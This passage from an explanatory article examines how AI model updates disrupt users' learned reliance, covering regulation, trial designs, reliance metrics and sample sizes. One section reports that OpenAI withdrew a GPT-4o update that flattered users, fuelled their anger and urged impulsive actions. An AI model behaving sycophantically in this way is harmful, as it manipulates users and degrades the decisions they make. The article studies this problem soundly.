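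A companion guideline from Microsoft advises developers of systems that learn over time, such as those that recommend content, to match the size and speed of a change to what users expect. Replacing most of the outputs at once can disorient people, but so can changing them too slowly. Someone who has just told a system her name expects it to use the name immediately. The guideline cites the box-sorting study, which compared kinds of update but not speeds, so the advice on speed rests more on judgement.

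The law deals more with whether a changed system may stay in use. As Ferrario and Hatherley read the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment if its intended purpose changes, or if an unplanned change affects its compliance with the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't trigger a new one. The Act also regulates the instructions given to organisations that use the system, and requires providers to monitor it after release. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that these rules don't settle how to tell a doctor about a permitted update that changes when she should rely on the system.

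They describe a similar approach in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration lets a medical device manufacturer specify in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will keep the device safe and effective while making them. The plan is written for the regulator to assess, so a manufacturer could follow it exactly and still leave a doctor with out-of-date habits, unless the plan also covers what users will learn about each change.

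### What OpenAI did with GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that it had said little about. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the version released on 25 April flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Three days later OpenAI began to restore an earlier version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

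Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI said it hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It admitted that its release notes had contained too little information and promised to communicate about updates proactively in future.

A disclosure threshold would have helped only if OpenAI had been measuring flattery. Once the company understood the problem, withdrawing the update was a better remedy than warning users, because someone whose anger a chatbot is encouraging will find it hard to discount what it tells her. Acting quickly also mattered, because after several months many users would have adapted to the new version and would have had to adapt again when the old one returned.

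OpenAI had the opposite problem four months later, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, after users protested. The protests show that people wanted the old model, but not that they made better decisions with it. If OpenAI had kept both models available from the start, people could have compared them on their own work before switching.

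By 2026 OpenAI was publishing separate notes on its models. In the 28 May entry of *Model Release Notes*, it told users that GPT-5.5 Instant was easier to read, more natural in conversation and less prone to long or bullet-heavy answers. It also warned that the canvas writing tool would no longer work with the model, though paying users could keep it for a limited time through older models. A user could recognise each of these changes, but the entry does not list any kind of question on which the new version is less accurate.

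In August 2026 OpenAI also used these notes to announce changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The changes included clearer guidance on responding to questions that rest on a false premise. Users can learn from such an entry how the company intends its model to behave, but they still need test results to know how far the model does so. OpenAI announces changes to the rest of the product on a separate page, its *ChatGPT release notes*. The late October entries there cover switching between accounts and higher usage limits, neither of which affects when to trust an answer.

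### Making the choice

The table applies this evidence to the situations a developer or deploying organisation is most likely to face.

| Situation | Best first step | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training can avoid many new errors at little cost in accuracy | Limit the change | The remaining errors may fall where users rely on the AI most |
| New errors fall in a group that users can recognise | Name the group and its error rate where people make the decision | Users may not know what to do instead |
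| New errors are frequent and follow no clear pattern | Keep the old version while working on a better update | The old version may get worse as the cases change |
| The old version is already getting worse | Update, and tell users where the new version differs | Users have to relearn at short notice |
| The new version causes harm that users can't easily detect | Withdraw it quickly | People who have adapted to it must change again |
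| The supplier is about to retire the old version | Compare both versions on your own cases before the shutdown | The notice period may be too short |

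## How to test whether the communication worked

To find out whether a change log helped users, a developer needs to compare people who get the same update with different messages. Comparing users' results before and after the update isn't enough, because the log and the new model arrive together. Results may improve because the model is better, or get worse even though the log prevented a larger loss.

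### Designing the trial

In the box-sorting game, Bansal and colleagues let players learn one version and settle before switching them to another. A trial of change logs could follow the same sequence:

1. Everyone works with the old version and learns the right answer after each case, until their results stop improving.
2. The model changes. A random half of the participants get an update that makes new errors, and the rest get an equally accurate one that only removes old errors.
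3. Within each half, the researchers randomly give people no message, a bare notice, a change log, a change log with side-by-side demonstrations, or a readable model.
4. Everyone keeps working until their results settle again.

The update without new errors shows the downside of a notice when there is nothing to warn about. A notice that makes people check everything could prevent mistakes when the update has new errors, but would only waste time when it has none.

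The learning phase has to be long enough for people's performance to level off. If they are still improving when the model changes, that improvement can hide the loss caused by the change. In *Learning to Trust*, a 2026 experiment on how people interpret an AI's stated confidence, participants kept getting better, block after block, at telling when the AI was right. The researchers should therefore decide in advance what counts as stable, such as similar scores in two consecutive blocks. They can exclude people who never learned the old version, but only before assigning the messages, because excluding people afterwards could make the groups differ. This may exclude many people, since most of Wang and Yin's participants hadn't learned the old model before it changed.

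If the group with the readable model used a different model from the others, it would also face different errors. Everyone should therefore use the same two models, both simple enough to read, but only this group should see the old and new rules side by side. Testing whether having a readable model from the start helps would require another group that could also read the rules during the learning phase.

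Two more groups would make the results easier to interpret. One stays on the old version, as in the box game. The other learns only the new version, which shows how well people can do with it when they have no habits from the old one.

How much feedback people get after the update could determine the test's result. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI advisor. In one experiment, the advisor argued for the right answer on the first four questions with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it always argued against an answer the participant had confidently got right. This resembles a new error in a system that someone has learned to trust.

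The feedback in a trial should match what real users get. When people were told the right answer after each question, an advisor with a good record talked 67% of them out of their right answer, and one with a bad record talked 21% out of theirs. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which weren't significantly different. In a trial with instant feedback, people who got no message would relearn quickly, so a change log would seem less useful than it would be to a doctor who waits 30 days for an outcome.

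### Measuring the loss and the recovery

Measures of joint performance have to include the time people spend reading the log. At the box game's average pay of about $20 an hour, a log that takes two minutes to read costs 67 cents. In the earlier example with 15 new errors per hundred boxes, knowing the new boundary was worth $3.20 per hundred, or 3.2 cents a box, so a reader would need 21 boxes to recover the 67 cents. If she would have worked out the boundary within 20 boxes anyway, the log wouldn't be worth reading. The simplest way to account for reading time is to give everyone the same total time for reading and playing.

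Liu offers formulas for the drop and the recovery. Let q₀ be a person's average result before the change and q(t) the result in a later block of cases. Then:

p(t) = q(t) ÷ q₀

Deepest drop = 1 − (lowest p)

Average loss = average of (1 − p), counting blocks above the old level as 0

Recovery time is the number of cases until p returns to a chosen level, such as 0.9, and stays there. In the chess experiment where the AI's advice suddenly got worse, the deepest drop was 0.70 and the average loss about 0.62. The average loss distinguishes someone who does badly for five cases from someone who never recovers, even if their lowest scores are the same. It fell to 0.56 when Liu used all 20 earlier trials as the baseline instead of the last ten, so researchers should choose the baseline before they see the results.

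These formulas suit updates that make the AI worse. After an update that improves the AI, returning to the old level may not be a full recovery, because people could now do better. The test should therefore also compare their final level with that of the people who learned only the new version.

Researchers should report reliance separately for the cases that the update changed:

Overreliance on new errors = (new errors accepted) ÷ (new errors seen)

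Underreliance on fixed errors = (fixed errors rejected) ÷ (fixed errors seen)

An overall acceptance rate can hide both. The table uses the box game's payoffs and invented results for two players, one who keeps her old habits and one who has read a change log.

| Kind of case | Cases | Accepted by the player with old habits | Accepted by the player who read the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both versions | 65 | 65 | 62 |
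| New errors | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Fixed errors | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| All cases | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Earnings | | $0.20 | $2.60 |

Both players accept 80% of the AI's answers, the same share as a player who knew the old version's boundary. But the player with old habits accepts every new error and rejects every answer that the update corrected. Such a difference could not have shown up in the adoption rate, which stayed unchanged in Wang and Yin's experiments.

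A message may also make people more cautious without teaching them where the AI errs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, separates caution from knowledge by treating checking as a detection task. Applied to accepting and rejecting outputs, its measure of sensitivity is:

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

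Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With the paper's correction for counts of zero, the player with old habits scores −1.15 and the player who read the log scores 2.06. A negative score means the player rejects right outputs more often than wrong ones. If a notice only made a player suspicious of everything, she would reject more of both, and d′ would barely change.

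*Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that accepting more advice improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can worsen them when the person is more accurate. A message could therefore improve joint performance just by making people less cautious about accepting advice, even if it doesn't help them recognise any new errors.

### Trust, agreement and belief

Trust ratings are easy to collect but are a poor measure of whether people rely on the right outputs. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked people, including doctors making diagnoses, to rate their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 decisions. In cases where a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.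 A message that raises trust could therefore reduce underreliance but increase overreliance.

Trust also poorly predicts what any one person will do. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that trust ratings explained only 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason report much stronger correlations, from 0.80 to 0.95, between trust and switching to the AI's answer, but they first averaged all the decisions made at each level of trust, which removes most of the differences between individuals. Satisfaction can be misleading too. In the gridworld experiment by Solomon and colleagues, people were happiest with the demonstration that led them to accept most of the harmful updates.

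Many researchers now measure behaviour instead, though not always in a way that shows whether reliance was appropriate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of AI-advised decisions. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. Thirteen measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance. The review included only studies with at least one objective measure of appropriate reliance, so the wider literature probably measures it less well. Most of the studies covered one-off interactions and 20 of the 22 used novices, so there is little established practice for measuring how experienced users' reliance changes after an update.

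About half of the studies in the review used a pair of measures that require people to answer before they see the AI's advice:

Relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers corrected after right advice) ÷ (wrong first answers followed by right advice)

Relative self-reliance = (right first answers kept after wrong advice) ÷ (right first answers followed by wrong advice)

These measures show whether the advice changed a decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that they can't show this when a person's first answer already matches the AI's. First answers also show whether some cases were harder even without the advice. In a trip-planning study that Liu reanalysed, complex tasks seemed to make people more vulnerable to wrong advice, but most of the difference disappeared once Liu accounted for how well they had done before seeing the advice.

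Asking users to answer before they see the system's output has a serious drawback in a test of updates. It makes them think about every case, so the trial might find no loss because its procedure prevented users from accepting outputs without thinking. Researchers could instead ask for first answers only in a separate set of cases at the end.

Asking what people believe about the AI can help explain why a message failed. The *Belief Update Gate* study by Biswas and colleagues shows how easily researchers can misread the answers. Its 240 participants did ten trials on each of three tasks, and after each trial they rated how likely the AI was to be right in future. The researchers compared these ratings with a standard rule for learning from evidence:

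Expected belief = (S × starting belief + AI successes) ÷ (S + AI successes + AI failures)

S is the number of cases the starting belief counts as. Someone who starts at 80% with an S of 10 should drop to about 73% after one failure.

On average, ratings moved about half as far as the rule predicts, with a slope of 0.494, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two-thirds of the ratings didn't move at all, and the slope among the rest was 0.949, so the average doesn't show that everyone learned slowly. Ratings were more likely to move when the outcome was further from what the person expected. The higher slope doesn't prove that people learn well once they react, because it leaves out every case where they didn't. People may also have learned something without changing their rating. Some participants never changed their rating in 30 trials, even though their ratings were about 30 points away from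 the AI's real accuracy.

In a trial of change logs, researchers could ask a doctor how many of 100 elderly patients she expects the AI to get right, once before the update and once after it. If the log reports that the AI has become less accurate for elderly patients but her estimate doesn't fall, she may have missed or disbelieved the log, and the developer could try a clearer format. If her estimate falls but she still accepts the same outputs, she may need advice on what to do instead.

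More accurate beliefs don't guarantee better decisions either. Liu reanalysed an experiment in which a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance judge it more accurately. When the AI was wrong, people who had taken the tutorial did no better, with an estimated change of −1.4 percentage points and a 95% interval from −8.9 to 6.0.

### How many people the trial needs

Suppose people who get no message accept 60% of new errors, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 40% among people who read a change log. *Maternal health service utilization in the Jimma Zone, Ethiopia*, a study preparing for a trial of phone messages, uses a standard formula for comparing two such shares:

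n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If each person makes one decision about a new error, and p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.4, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04, or about 94 people per group.

A trial that compares four kinds of message with no message has four chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance level among the four tests raises z₁ to 2.50 and the required sample size to about 134 per group.

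Repeated decisions reduce the number of people needed, but by less than one might expect, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. If each person makes m decisions, the total number of decisions has to be multiplied by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The correlation ρ is 0 if one person's decisions are no more alike than different people's decisions, and 1 if each person always makes the same decision. The table shows the number of people per group for the original two-group comparison.

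| New errors each person sees | People needed if ρ = 0.2 | People needed if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 94 |
| 5 | 34 | 57 |
| 10 | 27 | 52 |
| 50 | 21 | 48 |

A study needs far fewer participants if each one sees ten new errors instead of one, but increasing the number from ten to 50 reduces the sample very little further. Showing someone ten new errors also takes many cases. In the readmission example, new errors make up 2% of cases, so a participant would have to see about 500 patients. Researchers could include more new errors than would normally occur, but participants would then notice the change sooner than real users.

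The analysis must also account for the similarity between one person's decisions. Srinivasan and Thomason did this with a clustered bootstrap, which estimates how much the result varies by repeatedly resampling whole people instead of single decisions. However, if people get feedback, an average over ten new errors mixes what they learned from the message with what they learned from their mistakes. Only their first decision about a new error then shows the effect of the message alone, and the trial still needs 94 people per group for that comparison.

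### Testing in live use

An hour-long trial can't reproduce habits that users formed over a year. A developer can study real users by releasing the update in stages, giving it to a random set of hospitals first and varying what it tells them about the update. Hospitals that still have the old version show what would have happened without the update.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) shows why the comparison has to cover the same period. The study tested whether new Claude models had raised output among software developers at one company. Output was already rising for other reasons, so the researchers compared AI users with non-users in the same month. They also tested a made-up release date, which should show no effect if the method works. None of the three real releases had a statistically significant effect, but by the last one only 36 developers still had any months without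 AI use. A staged release can also leave too few people for comparison if the AI developer moves everyone to the new version too quickly.

Assigning whole hospitals to each group prevents doctors in different groups from sharing the log, but it requires more people. *Randomized community trial on nosocomial infection control educational module for nurses*, a trial protocol from Yemen, raised its sample from 93 nurses per group to 163 because nurses in the same hospital tend to be alike. It assumed 16 nurses per hospital and a within-hospital correlation of only 0.05.

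Developers can also give users test cases with known answers. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose secretly adding mistakes to an AI's advice and checking whether users catch them. Many countries require airports to do something similar by inserting images of weapons or bombs into some X-rays of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that these images sometimes look unrealistic.

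After an update, the developer can build the test from past patients whose outcomes are known and whom the new version gets wrong, instead of inventing mistakes. The test should also include cases that the update fixed, or a doctor could pass by rejecting everything. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills may make people too distrustful or anxious about being tricked, and recommend explaining the purpose to users afterwards. They also consider live drills too dangerous in some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons. A hospital could avoid the risk to patients by running the test as a separate exercise, though doctors may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

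Monitoring overrides takes less work, because many systems already record when a user rejects an output. The developer should count overrides separately for each group of cases named in the change log. Suppose doctors override 3% of predictions for elderly patients before the update, and the change log lists an error rate of about 10% for those patients in the new version. If the override rate stays at 3%, the doctors probably aren't using the log. If it rises to 10%, they have reacted, but they may be overriding the wrong predictions. To find out, the developer has to check the overrides against later outcomes or use test cases with known answers.
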